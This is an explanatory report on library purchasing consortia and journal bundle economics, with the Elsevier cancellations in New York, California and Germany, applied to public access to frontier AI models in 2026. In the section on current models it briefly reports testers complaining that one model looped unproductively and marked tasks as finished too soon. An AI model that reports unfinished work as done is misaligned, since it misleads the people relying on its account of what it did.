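# Library-style purchasing consortia and public access to frontier AI

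## How library consortia buy, and how AI access is sold

A purchasing consortium is a group of libraries or other institutions that negotiates one agreement with a seller for all its members. Libraries have bought electronic journals, databases and e-books this way for about thirty years, mostly from a few large companies that are unlikely to lower their prices for a single library. Universities, governments and some public libraries have also begun to buy AI access jointly. Whether this approach could get the public a fair deal on frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) depends on how consortia work and what AI companies sell.

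*Stronger Together*, Rupchan's chapter on Canadian and American academic libraries, dates interest in library cooperation to at least the 1880s. Ten American universities set up a shared store for little-used research material in 1949, and librarians founded nearly a hundred academic consortia in the late 1960s alone. By the early 2000s, buying digital resources jointly had become central to academic collecting. Nearly all members of the Association of Research Libraries, which brings together large research libraries in the United States and Canada, belong to consortia chiefly for that purpose. Consortia vary widely in size. The British Columbia Electronic Library Network negotiates licences for 34 libraries, while The Alberta Library has more than 300 members.

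### From members' wishes to renewal

Practice varies, but a joint purchase usually begins with staff asking members what their readers use, what they can pay and which terms they need. The answers conflict, since a research university may want a contract that helps its authors publish openly, while a small teaching college wants the lowest bill. Ithaka S+R, a research organisation, interviewed 50 leaders and staff of library collaborations. It reports that Virginia's consortium, VIVA, handles these conflicts across 71 academic libraries by using an assessment tool to show members its priorities, which include fit with the curriculum, cost-effectiveness and relevance to the whole state.

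The two sides then negotiate the price, who counts as an authorised reader, how many people may use a title at once and whether one library may lend to another. Rupchan notes that many licences for electronic material restrict the kind of sharing that libraries joined consortia to get. One reason to have a central team negotiate is that the work takes skill. In a survey Rupchan cites, most respondents felt that their professional education had not prepared them properly for licensing and negotiation.

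The consortium then puts the terms to its members and splits the bill. An equal split is simple but hard on small members. If thirty members split a $300,000 licence this way, a rural college pays $10,000, the same as the state university. Sliding fees depend on a member's budget, size or type. Under a cost share, only the libraries that take a service pay for it. Public money can cover part of the bill, as in Virginia, where the state legislature helps fund VIVA.

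After that, someone has to track the end date, collect usage figures and start renewal talks early enough that members can still leave. Multi-year deals save work, but they can oblige a library to keep paying after its budget has fallen. Many collaborations rely on volunteers from member libraries, and Ithaka S+R found that such projects move more slowly than those with dedicated staff. Delays are less of a problem for multi-year journal contracts than for AI services, whose prices sometimes change within weeks.

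VIVA says it has avoided more than $1 billion in costs since its founding in 1994. The figure compares what the consortium paid with what Virginia's public institutions would have spent buying the same resources separately. A small college buying alone would presumably have gone without many of them, so some of the $1 billion is better described as extra access than as money saved.

### Binding members, or only making them an offer

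Some consortia can sign agreements that bind all their members, either because the members gave them that authority beforehand or because the consortium pays from a central fund. Others can only negotiate opt-in agreements, which each member may accept or refuse. Rupchan stresses that a consortium needs clear legal authority before it buys or accepts terms on its members' behalf.

The difference matters most in negotiations. A negotiator who can commit thirty universities can guarantee the seller their business and credibly threaten to withdraw all of it. With an opt-in agreement, the seller has to guess how many will sign and may hold back its best discount until it knows. It can also bypass the consortium and approach members individually. Overlapping memberships weaken the consortium's position further, because a library in several consortia may receive several offers for the same product.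 Rupchan points to conflict when a consortium has negotiated a price by assuming a certain number of participants and some of them then go elsewhere.

The main reason libraries avoid binding commitments is that they want to keep control of their budgets. A specialised library that buys a journal bundle (a multi-year subscription to most or all of one publisher's journals at a single price) may pay for many journals that nobody there reads, so it values the right to refuse. Ithaka S+R's interviewees said that some collaborations keep their leadership vague on purpose, to keep members free of serious commitments. The Ivy Plus Libraries Confederation is built this way. Its 13 academic libraries each govern themselves and act together by consensus, which makes joint action harder.

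How a consortium buys depends on who can sign contracts and whose money is being spent, and its organisation chart is a poor guide to either. Ithaka S+R distinguishes collaborations led by an executive director, collaborations that delegate decisions to committees and project teams, and looser ones in which a coordinator helps libraries that take part voluntarily. Even a strong director may have only opt-in agreements to offer.

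### The strongest models on sale in December 2026

AI companies bill most professional use by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. They charge one rate for input, the text a user submits, and a higher rate for output, the text the model generates. The table gives standard rates on 5 December 2026 for the strongest models the public can buy.

| Model | Company | On general sale since | Dollars per million tokens (input / output) |
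|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 8 / 40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November 2026 | 4 / 20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | 8 / 40 |

Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, calls Carbon Google's strongest model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects. Whether Carbon, Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is best depends on the work, and benchmarks can't replace a trial with an institution's own users. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable scored 49.1% to Carbon's 41.1% on a test of whether a software patch is good enough to merge, while Carbon led on business automation by 53.9% to 51.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a week after that comparison. Its benchmark results were impressive, but early testers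 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and marked tasks as finished too soon, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements.

Some models are also not available to every buyer who can pay, and a consortium can bargain only over what a company is willing to sell to its members. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and that organisations must apply for Mythos, which Anthropic reserves for cybersecurity and biomedical work. Google gave Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders for about two weeks before it opened general sales.

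### Six ways to get access

Most people first use these systems through free tiers. The companies limit how much free users can do and usually keep their strongest models for paying customers. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as available to all users, for instance, but Franzen lists it under paid plans.

Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that an individual needs Google's Ultra plan to use Carbon in the Gemini app. Ultra starts at $100 a month in the United States, and Google has given no date for bringing Carbon to cheaper plans. Most households can't afford $1,200 a year, which is the clearest reason for a public institution to buy access on their behalf.

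Institutions often pay a seat price, a fixed charge per named user regardless of how much that person uses the service. The bill is easy to predict, but choosing who gets a seat is awkward. *Strategies for Acquiring Access to Generative AI Services and Systems* (Taylor and Goldenberg-Hart, 2026) reports that university staff had this problem. It covers discussions that the Coalition for Networked Information, a body of universities and libraries, held with more than twenty member organisations in October 2024 and March 2025. A seat also does not guarantee a particular model. The models and limits available to business and university customers change over time, according to OpenAI's help page for them, *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*.

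Usage-based pricing, which rises with the amount of AI processing used, is usually billed by the token. OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adds up the results. At Fable's rates, a question with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs $0.016 plus $0.040, or 5.6 cents. If each of a city library's 50,000 cardholders asked one such question a day, the library would owe about $1 million a year. A hypothetical $20 monthly seat would cost less than token billing only for users who asked more than 357 such questions a month.

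Long tasks cost far more. Franzen reports that Fable averaged $6.72 per task in a demanding software test, the price of 120 of those questions. Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model that costs half as much per token, averaged $12.82 per task at its highest effort setting and scored almost the same. At its highest setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting down. A consortium that negotiates a discount on tokens may therefore save less than one that teaches its members which model and setting to choose.

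Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell other firms' models through their cloud services, and a university that already has a cloud contract can add a model to it without a new round of procurement. These resellers do not seem to compete, at least on list prices. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on a price-tracking site, shows the same $8 and $40 from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, with 10% more for processing in the United States only. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, Amazon's page for the previous model, lists the same 10% premium for keeping requests with very long inputs in one region.

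Finally, an institution can host an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. No data then has to leave the building, and one participant in Taylor and Goldenberg-Hart's discussions called local processing the "ultimate in data privacy". Hosting is expensive because the institution must pay for specialised chips and staff to run them, and participants found outside suppliers cheaper. The institution also gives up the best models, since none of the three in the table is open-weight.

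Universities often combine these routes through a model gateway, software that gives users access to models from several suppliers in one place and lets the institution set rules and budgets. Their IT departments usually lead the buying, and Taylor and Goldenberg-Hart found that the contracts resemble ordinary IT agreements more than library licences. Participants were exploring several alternatives, including negotiation through a consortium. The librarians with experience of consortium buying may therefore work in a different office from the person who signs the AI contract.

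### Three words for the bargaining

An outside option is what a buyer or seller has left if the negotiation fails. A university that already runs a decent open-weight model for its students can turn down a price rise that a university with no alternative would have to accept.

Price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for the same thing, according to what each will pay. For example, a publisher might charge a rich research university ten times what it charges a small college for the same journals. The term is neutral, since the practice can help the small college, which might otherwise go without the journals.

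Lock-in is a buyer's dependence on a seller because switching would take a lot of money or work. A college whose lecturers have built two hundred course assistants in one company's software will accept a steep price increase at renewal rather than move them.

Joint purchasing works mainly by worsening the seller's outside option, which is what it gets if there is no deal. A large seller loses little if one library refuses, but more if a whole group does.

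### Six tests of fair terms

This report applies its own six tests to every case that follows. The people who signed the contracts may have had other aims. A contract can do well on one test and badly on another, so the report does not combine the results into a single score.

1. Affordable and predictable price. Members should be able to pay from their ordinary budgets and know roughly what next year will cost. AI prices move in both directions: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for the model that the company launched in September 2026, has rates of $10 and $50, a quarter above those of its November successor, while Google doubled Carbon's rates three weeks after general sales began.

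2. Breadth of access. This covers both who gets in and what they get. A contract for every student that includes only a weaker model is broad in one sense and narrow in the other. Academic licences for electronic material may already shut out alumni and local residents, and an AI contract could do the same.

3. Privacy. The seller should not keep users' questions longer than the service needs, or train models on them without permission. The institution matters here too, since a gateway that shields users from the supplier also lets administrators monitor how people use it.

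4. Auditability, the buyer's ability to check, directly or through an independent party, what a service does and whether the seller keeps its promises. Participants in Taylor and Goldenberg-Hart's discussions pointed out that even with a supplier's privacy assurances they were trusting systems outside their control.

5. Freedom to leave. Short terms help, as do the right to take data and custom tools elsewhere and a realistic alternative to go to. The usage licences that universities described to Taylor and Goldenberg-Hart typically ran for only one or two years. That makes leaving easier, but it also gives the seller an early chance to raise the price.

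6. Open contract terms. Other buyers, and the public that pays, should be able to read the price and the conditions. A non-disclosure clause, which stops a buyer from revealing them, fails this test however good the price behind it.

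## The journal bundle and what libraries paid for it

In the early 1990s journal prices were rising by about 10% a year, and library budgets could not keep up. Each increase led some libraries to cancel subscriptions, and publishers then raised prices again for those that remained. Poynder's *The Big Deal* describes how Jan Velterop, a manager at the publisher Academic Press, drew a graph of this spiral and extended it to the point where a journal had one subscriber left.

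Velterop responded by selling all 200 of the company's journals together to every British university for one fee, which the national funding council paid. The deal took effect in January 1996 and was the first journal bundle. Universities could not drop individual titles, which broke the cycle of cancellations, and Academic Press no longer had to check which university was entitled to which journal online. The fee also put less pressure on the universities' library budgets. Other publishers soon copied the idea and sold their bundles to library consortia.

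### OhioLINK's bargain

OhioLINK, the consortium of Ohio's academic libraries, was one of the first to sign such deals. Its members defended the deals in D-Lib Magazine's *Letters to the Editor* (2001). Each university kept paying what it had spent on a publisher's print journals, plus a small surcharge and a yearly increase fixed in advance, and received online access to all of the publisher's journals. Ohio's universities had each subscribed to about 280 Elsevier journals on average, and the deal gave each of them access to more than 1,200.

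Readers used the new titles. The average university had held 659 of the journals in OhioLINK's collection in print, and in 2000 its readers downloaded articles from 2,681 of them. Even Ohio State, which already had 1,376 on paper, recorded downloads from 3,050. The state's 38 independent liberal arts colleges and 23 community and technical colleges had held very few journals, so almost the whole collection was new to them. However, a title counted as used after a single download, so these figures show the range of titles people read but not how much they read.

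The extra access cost publishers very little. *The Oligopoly of Academic Publishers in the Digital Era* explains that once a journal is online, serving another subscriber costs close to nothing, and the price then depends on how badly buyers need the journal and what they can pay. Publishers wanted dependable income from a whole state, which OhioLINK could give them. The consortium used its size to get better terms for lending between libraries, some years before publishers offered them to everyone. Its members' bills still kept rising, but one Ohio librarian boasted that the increases now bought far more titles, whereas before they had paid more and more for fewer.

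### Frazier's warning

Kenneth Frazier, director of libraries at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, urged other directors not to sign. *The Librarians' Dilemma* (Frazier, 2001) popularised the name "Big Deal" and compared the libraries' position to the prisoner's dilemma. In that puzzle, each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Any one library gains by signing, because its readers immediately get more journals. But if most libraries sign, the largest publishers become indispensable and can charge all of them more.

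Frazier's strongest point was that libraries could not cancel individual journals in the bundle. When the editors and authors left an Elsevier journal on logic programming to start a rival at Cambridge University Press, libraries with the bundle had to keep paying for the Elsevier journal. Frazier also calculated that a 7% annual increase would double the price in a decade.

OhioLINK's members replied that their contracts lasted three years at most and that the publisher had as much to lose from a break as they did. Elsevier answered that it sold many smaller packages and that most of its electronic licences did not cover its full list of journals. Frazier conceded that Ohio's libraries had acted rationally and thought the bundle might suit libraries whose budgets grew by 7 to 10% a year, but Wisconsin expected no budget increase for two years.

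Each side argued from its own library's holdings. Wisconsin had about 600 Elsevier journals on paper and could hold out against the bundle, while Ohio University had about 275. A consortium should be a good remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, since its members can agree to refuse together. OhioLINK's members had instead agreed to buy together, which was the sensible choice for a college with hardly any journals.

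### The terms of a typical bundle

Publishers had no good way to price an electronic collection, so they started from what each library had spent on print journals. *Secrets of the Big Deal journal pricing* (Bergstrom, 2014) reports that early contracts ran for five years, began 10 to 15% above a library's print spending and rose by 7% a year. After renewal, the price rose by around 5% a year unless the library bargained hard. On these terms, a library that had spent $1 million on a publisher's print journals and started at the 10% premium would pay $1.1 million in the first year, $1.44 million in the fifth and $1.84 million in the tenth.

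Academic Press had meant this formula to last three years. The company's former chief executive told Poynder that tying the price to old paper subscriptions was a "fundamental weakness". But any new formula would have raised some libraries' bills and lowered others', and a Taylor & Francis director said that only the customers who stood to pay less were keen on a change. The formula was still standard in 2012. *The State of Large-Publisher Bundles in 2012* (Strieb and Blixrud, 2013), a survey of members of the Association of Research Libraries, found that 82% of contracts with the four largest publishers were still based on print subscriptions, often from the 1990s.

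The same survey shows that libraries had little room to cut back during a contract. Of the contracts that respondents were free to describe, 39% ruled out cancelling any title before the end of the term, and another 24% allowed it only if the library declared a financial emergency. Libraries did trim their bundles between contracts. The share of Elsevier bundles that covered the publisher's full list fell from 32% in 2006 to 23% in 2012, although more libraries bought a bundle of some kind.

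Many contracts also forbade libraries to tell anyone what they paid. In 2012, 25% of the libraries that answered about Elsevier had signed a non-disclosure clause, as had 28% of those that answered about Springer. For Wiley, the share had fallen from 61% in 2006 to 21% in 2012, so publishers could evidently do business without the clause when enough customers objected.

### How a bundle captures value

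Suppose a publisher sells one chemistry journal and one history journal to two libraries. The most each library would pay is as follows.

| Library | Chemistry journal | History journal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical university | $10,000 | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| Liberal arts college | $6,000 | $10,000 | $16,000 |

If the publisher has to set one price per journal, it earns the most by charging $6,000. Both libraries buy both journals, and the publisher earns $24,000. Each library pays $12,000 for a pair it values at $16,000. If the publisher sells only the pair, it can charge $16,000 and earn $32,000. Each library gets the same two journals but pays a third more.

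Now suppose each library would pay only $3,000 for its less favoured journal. If the publisher sells the journals separately, it earns the most by charging $10,000 each, and each library buys just one. If it bundles them, it can sell both to each library for $13,000. Readers gain access to twice as many journals, but each library pays the full $3,000 that the second one is worth to it.

The bundle works here because the libraries would all pay the same total, even though they value individual journals differently. Real libraries vary enormously in what they would pay in total, and a single price that suited a large research university would shut out a small college. A publisher therefore does best by selling the bundle at a separate price for each library, which is price discrimination. A library's past print spending gave the publisher a good estimate of what that library could pay. Non-disclosure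 clauses made it harder for a library to find out that a similar one was paying less.

### What the contracts revealed

The best evidence on bundle prices comes from *Evaluating big deal journal bundles* (Bergstrom, Courant, McAfee and Williams, 2014), in which four American economists compared what universities paid in 2009. Half the librarians they approached shared their figures willingly, according to STM Publishing News' *Journal Price Tags Revealed*. For the other half, the economists used state laws that require public institutions to release their records. Elsevier sued to stop Washington State University from handing over its contract, arguing that the price was a trade secret, and lost. It also contested a request in Texas and lost, according to The Taper's *Weekend Big Deal Longread for Friday, Sept. 13, 2019*.

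Library Journal's *Study* describes a sample of more than 360 contracts from 55 university libraries and 12 consortia, covering six commercial and three nonprofit publishers.

Similar universities often paid very different prices. Michigan paid Elsevier $2,164,830 and Wisconsin paid $1,215,516, although Michigan had only 12% more students and awarded 13% more PhDs. ZME Science points out that Michigan's acquisitions budget was almost double Wisconsin's. (Frazier's library had evidently accepted the bundle by then, since the study lists it among the buyers of Elsevier's full collection.) Tennessee was slightly larger than Colorado State by both measures but paid Elsevier $579,815, while Colorado State paid $1,319,633. For Wiley's journals, Oregon paid $285,036 and Oklahoma State, which was about the same size, paid $185,795.

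Size and research activity explain much of the variation in what libraries paid. In the study's statistical model, each additional PhD a university awarded in a year was associated with paying Elsevier about $2,290 more. A spokesperson for Sage told Library Journal that the company's prices reflected enrolment and research intensity. Neither factor explains the gap between Tennessee and Colorado State. Bergstrom attributes such differences mostly to what each library spent in the late 1990s, and partly to how hard it bargained.

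The economists compared publishers by dividing the price of each bundle by the number of citations its journals received. The table shows the results for universities that award more than 50 PhDs a year and for institutions that teach mainly up to master's level.

| Publisher | Cost per citation, research universities | Cost per citation, master's institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit publishers | $1.01 | $0.70 |
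| Elsevier | $2.25 | $0.14 |
| Springer | $2.90 | $0.45 |
| Wiley | $5.19 | $0.48 |
| Emerald | $6.94 | $1.89 |
| Sage | $7.24 | $1.69 |
| Taylor & Francis | $10.80 | no contracts in sample |

Research universities paid Elsevier more than twice as much per citation as they paid nonprofit publishers. If a university skipped the poorest-value nonprofit journals and gave up a tenth of the citations, it paid nonprofits $0.69 per citation, less than a third of Elsevier's price.

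At master's institutions, the three largest commercial publishers charged less per citation than the nonprofits, and Elsevier charged about a fifth as much. These colleges paid Elsevier $72,531 on average, against $1,208,012 for research universities. The measure probably overstates the bundle's value to them, because it counts citations by researchers everywhere, and a teaching college may have little use for a heavily cited chemistry journal. Even so, price discrimination gave small colleges access at a low price, as OhioLINK's members had said it would.

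### Did readers use what libraries bought?

Bundles look cheap per use. Poynder reports a University of Pittsburgh study that put the cost of each reading at $2.97 for bundled journals and $14.88 for printed ones, though some of that gap must come from the convenience of reading online. In *'Big Deal' Journal Subscription Packages*, Li and Lemley (2015) found that an article cost their biomedical library $6.04 in a bundle, $17.19 through individual journal subscriptions and $15.35 by interlibrary loan. At those prices, replacing the bundle with loans would save money only if readers requested fewer than about 39% of the articles they now open.

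Such averages hide how unevenly people use a bundle. Library Journal notes that the less-cited half of the 2,200 titles in Elsevier's main collection drew only 5% of the collection's citations. In *Is It Such a Big Deal?*, Shu, Mongeon and colleagues studied a sample of North American universities whose journal collections had grown almost fivefold between 1986 and 2011. Bundles lowered the average price per journal, but researchers cited a shrinking fraction of the journals their libraries bought, and the cost per cited journal rose. Citations don't capture reading by students and others who read without publishing, so they are a harsher test than downloads, and probably too harsh for a teaching college.

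A low unit price is also little help to a library that cannot afford the total. Deborah Shorley, who ran the library at Imperial College London, told Poynder that publishers were offering a Rolls-Royce to people who now wanted a Volkswagen. Publishers blamed the universities. *Open access*, a commercial publisher's account of the dispute, argues that research output had grown with research funding while libraries' share of university spending had fallen from 4% to 2%. That complaint is fair, but it does not explain why Colorado State paid more than twice as much as Tennessee.

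Libraries took much of the money for bundles from what they spent on books and smaller publishers' journals. Pricing bundles on past spending made this worse because it protected publishers whose prices were already high. When BioOne, a nonprofit collection of biology journals, offered its bundle to Ohio University, it ignored past spending and asked for nearly four times what the library had been paying for the printed titles. OhioLINK's members said they could not afford to let low-priced publishers correct their prices upward while they were still trying to contain what the expensive ones charged.

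### What secrecy did to prices

A librarian who doesn't know what others pay can't tell a good offer from a bad one. Bergstrom suspects that publishers wanted confidentiality partly for this reason and partly to hide how much more they charged than nonprofits did. The evidence that secrecy affected prices is indirect, since the economists did not compare secret contracts with open ones. Secrecy may have helped some buyers, because a publisher has a reason to give fewer discounts if every customer can see them.

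It's unlikely to have helped buyers as a whole, though. The legal right to see a contract was not enough either. Michigan and Wisconsin are both public universities, yet their prices differed by almost a million dollars. Someone has to request the contracts, compare them and keep the results current. SPARC, a group that promotes open access to research, did this for some years in its *Big Deal Knowledge Base*, a public database of nearly 12,000 prices. It closed the database in February 2023 because collecting new figures took more time than the database's use seemed to justify.

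The people who read the journals rarely see the prices. *Big Deal cancellations and scholarly publishing* (Hare, Mongeon and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 academics and doctoral students at three Canadian universities. All of them thought the publishing system was absurd, but several did not know what a subscription cost. Readers who never see the price have little reason to accept a smaller bundle, and publishers could count on that when a library threatened to leave.

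### What joint buying changed

Consortia did get some prices down. The University of California's ten campuses bought Elsevier's journals under one contract for $8,760,968, or about $876,000 per campus. Auburn, with about as many students as the average California campus and half as many PhDs, paid $1,252,544. Library Journal reports that the economists singled out California as a place where bargaining had cut prices significantly. Some universities also did well without joint buying. Tennessee paid less than the California average under a contract in its own name, and Stanford and the California Institute of Technology saved even more by refusing bundles and choosing individual journals (Bergstrom 2010, *Librarians and the terrible fix*).

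Libraries that bought together also paid unequal prices. Springer charged a group of large Midwestern universities about $10 per student and a group in Georgia about $7, although the two groups awarded PhDs at almost the same rate for their size. The packages may have differed somewhat, but a consortium seems to have needed to know what other consortia paid as much as a single library needed to know what its neighbours paid.

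Joint buying barely changed how publishers set prices. By 2012, consortia handled 97% of research libraries' Springer contracts and 96% of their Wiley contracts, but most of those prices were still based on print spending in the 1990s. Negotiators argued over the yearly increase and left the starting figure alone, understandably, since a consortium that reopened it would have had to tell some of its own members to pay more.

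Publishers also set the price a library would pay if it left the bundle and bought only the journals it needed. Poynder estimates that a library spending £1 million on a bundle would pay about £1.2 million to buy the same number of titles individually. In Canada, consortia held down price increases on bundles, but Western News reports that publishers raised the list prices of individual journals just enough to eliminate the savings from cancelling. To get a better deal, a consortium needed an alternative whose price the publisher did not set.

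## Cancelling the bundle in New York, Germany and California

By the late 2010s, a library that dropped its journal bundle could find many of the missing articles elsewhere. It usually kept the back issues it had already paid for, authors put free copies of their papers online, other libraries lent their copies, and pirate sites copied paywalled articles in bulk. The State University of New York (SUNY), a consortium of German institutions and the University of California all relied on these alternatives when they refused Elsevier's terms. New York got a smaller package of journals. Germany went more than five years without a national contract and then got a price about 40% lower. California got much more for roughly the same price as before.

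### New York compares prices

SUNY has more than 60 institutions, from research universities to community colleges. SPARC (2020), in a summary of three cancellations, reports that the system was paying Elsevier over $9 million a year when talks began in December 2018 and hoped to save at least $1 million. Its negotiators pointed out that the City University of New York, a system of comparable size, paid $3 million less. Iowa State University requested public records of what other universities paid and found that its bill was twice Oregon State's.

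According to SPARC, SUNY's talks with Elsevier changed once the faculty senate passed a resolution supporting cancellation, because Elsevier could no longer count on professors to protest. SUNY's librarians used software called Unsub to work out which journals mattered most to their readers, and bought those individually. They also got 10% off the fees authors pay to publish open access, and did not sign a non-disclosure clause.

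The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill replaced a $2.6 million bundle with subscriptions to 395 journals for $1.6 million, achieving the saving it had aimed for. However, the new contract did not limit future price rises, and the library expected to cut more titles the following year. During the talks, Elsevier had tried to gain time by asking the library to renew for one more year while they negotiated. When the library refused, Elsevier asked for a letter guaranteeing payment for continued access, which the library eventually signed.

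### What California wanted

The University of California's ten campuses produce nearly 10% of American research articles. The university wanted all of its articles in Elsevier journals to be open access (free for anyone to read) unless the author objected. Under the old system it paid Elsevier twice, because Elsevier did not lower the subscription when authors paid to make their articles free. *UC achieves another big win in its long battle* (Hiltzik, 2021) puts the subscription at about $11 million a year and the open publication fees at about $1 million more.

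The university therefore asked for a read-and-publish agreement, a contract covering both access to a publisher's journals and open publication of members' articles. In November 2018 it proposed to pay 10% less in total. Elsevier's counter-offer would have raised costs by about 80%, or $30 million over three years, according to an open statement by the University of California (2019). An article in Black Press USA defending Elsevier describes a much more generous offer, in which the company would raise subscription costs only with inflation and pay for five times as much open publishing. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the university priced the offer as if every article were open, while Elsevier had assumed far fewer would be.

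The university then dropped its demand for a cut and offered to keep total spending unchanged. Three days later, on 28 February 2019, it ended the talks.

Professors were involved from the start. The chair and vice-chair of the faculty senate's library committee sat on the negotiating team, and the senate endorsed the break the day it happened. The senate later asked departments not to take out their own Elsevier subscriptions, which made it harder for the company to bypass the libraries. infoDOCKET's *University of California Decides Not to Renew Systemwide Contract with Elsevier* (2019) records that in August 2019 a group of prominent professors said they would step down from Elsevier's editorial boards until it agreed to restart talks. Elsevier needed these professors as authors and editors as well as readers, so they could threaten to withhold their work, which ordinary customers cannot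 do.

### Getting articles without a contract

Elsevier kept its service on until 10 July 2019. California's researchers then lost direct access to articles published from that January onwards and to older issues of some journals, but they kept most earlier articles. About 15% of the new articles in Elsevier's journals were open access anyway, according to Ithaka S+R's *What's the Big Deal?*. For the rest, the university pointed readers to tools that search for free copies, to the articles' authors and to interlibrary loan. For urgent needs, such as a doctor's, it also paid a document delivery service that sells single articles almost immediately.

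Jeffrey MacKie-Mason, who co-chaired the negotiating team, told Hiltzik that there was "not a single article we could not gain legal access to". Hwang (2020) reports in *UC's termination of Elsevier contract has had limited negative impact* that the Los Angeles campus received only 15 to 20% of the loan requests it had projected, and that its head librarian received perhaps six emails about the break. The librarian concluded that people were finding other articles or going without.

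More than 7,300 people answered the University of California's *UC poll on impact of loss of access to current Elsevier articles* (2020), and over a quarter said they had not tried to get the articles they lacked. Asking a colleague at another institution was the most common method (37%), ahead of finding a copy online (27%) and interlibrary loan (14%). A third of respondents said the loss had significantly affected their work and another 44% reported some effect, but only 14% wanted the university to do whatever it took to reach a quick agreement.

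Medical researchers had a harder time. In the health sciences, 52% reported a significant effect and 24% wanted a quick agreement. The poll was informal and lacked a proper sample, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between medicine and other fields is large enough to take seriously.

### What 89 professors told librarians

Ithaka S+R's study covers ten American universities and the Freie Universität Berlin. About half had recently lost access to a publisher's journals, and the others were considering or facing a cancellation. Each library chose two departments that were likely to suffer and interviewed seven to twelve researchers between them, for a total of 89 across all the universities.

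Professors who had lost access reported little harm in the first year or two. One called the loss a "loss to efficiency amounting to inconvenience". Those who still had access expected more harm than colleagues elsewhere had experienced. When researchers hit a paywall, they decided whether the abstract was enough, looked for a free copy or a substitute, and if necessary wrote to a colleague or the author. They used interlibrary loan sparingly because they thought it was slow. Some got access by reviewing manuscripts for Elsevier, which gives reviewers 30 days of access, and one knew of younger colleagues who saved their 30 days until they needed them.

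Just over half of the Berlin researchers used Sci-Hub, the best-known pirate site. Few of the American researchers said they used it, and many had never heard of it. This suggests that researchers can cope without piracy, although Ithaka S+R thinks the Americans may have hidden their use from the librarians who interviewed them.

The libraries picked departments with a lot to lose, so the mild reactions are fairly good evidence about the short-term effect on professors. The study left out students, and it could not count useful papers that researchers missed without knowing it. Interviewees expected the trouble to grow as their back issues aged. Ithaka S+R also cites a 2019 Swedish survey in which about half of respondents said that losing Elsevier had harmed their work, a result closer to the California poll than to the interviews.

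Many of the workarounds also depended on other institutions' subscriptions. The colleague who emails a PDF and the library that lends an article usually belong to institutions that still pay. Cancelling is therefore easiest for the first few buyers and would be harder if everyone did it.

### The agreement of 2021

Formal talks resumed in the summer of 2020. The University of California's *Update on open access and academic journal contracts* (2021) says that Elsevier had changed course under new leadership and begun to experiment with open-access contracts in Europe. The two sides announced an agreement in March 2021. The table compares that agreement with their earlier proposals.

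| | University's position, 2018–19 | Elsevier's proposal, January 2019 | Agreement, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Default for all articles | A limited number of articles | Default in nearly all journals |
| Total cost | 10% lower, later unchanged | About 80% higher if all articles were open | Roughly unchanged |
| *Cell* and *Lancet* journals | Included | Excluded | Included, with full support from September 2022 |
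| Permanent rights to articles | Included | Given up for many journals | Optional extra |

*The Biggest Big Deal* (2021), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, reports that the libraries' payment for about 4,400 articles was capped at $10.7 million in the first year, with the cap rising by 2.6% a year. Reading access to the journals was included at no extra cost, and the university's researchers gained access to journals it had not subscribed to before.

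Libraries and authors share the fee for each article. If a journal normally charges $3,000, the agreement's 15% discount lowers the fee to $2,550. The libraries pay the first $1,000 and the author pays the remaining $1,550 from a research grant. If the author has no grant money for this, the libraries pay the whole fee.

Hiltzik values the agreement at about $13 million, which is what the university had expected to pay in 2018 if it renewed the old contract. The university counted this as a 7% reduction after inflation. Keeping the bill unchanged was a good result, because a university that publishes as much as California does would normally pay more when charged for publishing than when charged for reading.

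The university made a concession on permanent rights to journals. It had rejected the 2019 offer partly because it would have lost those rights for many journals, but in the 2021 agreement they cost over $1 million extra. Rights to older issues had been one of the main things that let its researchers keep reading articles during the dispute.

### Germany waits longer

Projekt DEAL, which negotiates with large publishers on behalf of German universities and research organisations, also wanted read-and-publish agreements. Its talks with Elsevier collapsed in 2018, and DEAL's spokesman blamed the company's "excessive demands". The Freie Universität had already left its Elsevier contract at the end of 2017 and lost subscription access to new articles. DEAL signed with Elsevier's rivals Wiley in 2019 and Springer Nature in 2020.

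Elsevier finally signed a contract in September 2023 that runs to the end of 2028. Institutions pay €2,550 for each article in most of the journals that also sell subscriptions, and €6,450 for each article in such journals in the *Cell* and *Lancet* groups. They can read almost everything Elsevier publishes and keep permanent rights to whatever it publishes during the contract. According to the consortium's entry in ESAC, a public registry of such agreements, the estimated total cost is about 40% less than German institutions used to pay for subscriptions.

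Times Higher Education's *Germany finally seals 'milestone' publishing deal with Elsevier* (2023) reports that DEAL aimed to pay well below the €2,750 per article in its earlier agreements and got a 7% reduction. But the fee rises by 3% a year from 2025, reaching about €2,790 in 2027.

The contract is also opt-in, unlike the earlier ones with Wiley and Springer Nature, which some institutions felt forced into. Around 900 institutions are eligible. To encourage them to join, the contract lowers the fee by €50 an article, to €2,500, if those that join account for more than 90% of Germany's 2022 output in Elsevier journals. This is a sensible way to reward participation without compelling anyone, though the discount is small. Some universities may no longer have had the money to join, having had five years without Elsevier to spend it on other things.

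DEAL planned to buy permanent rights to everything Elsevier had published up to 2022, but according to the DEAL Consortium's *Elsevier* page, the plan is on hold because an application for research funding failed.

### Did free copies weaken the publishers?

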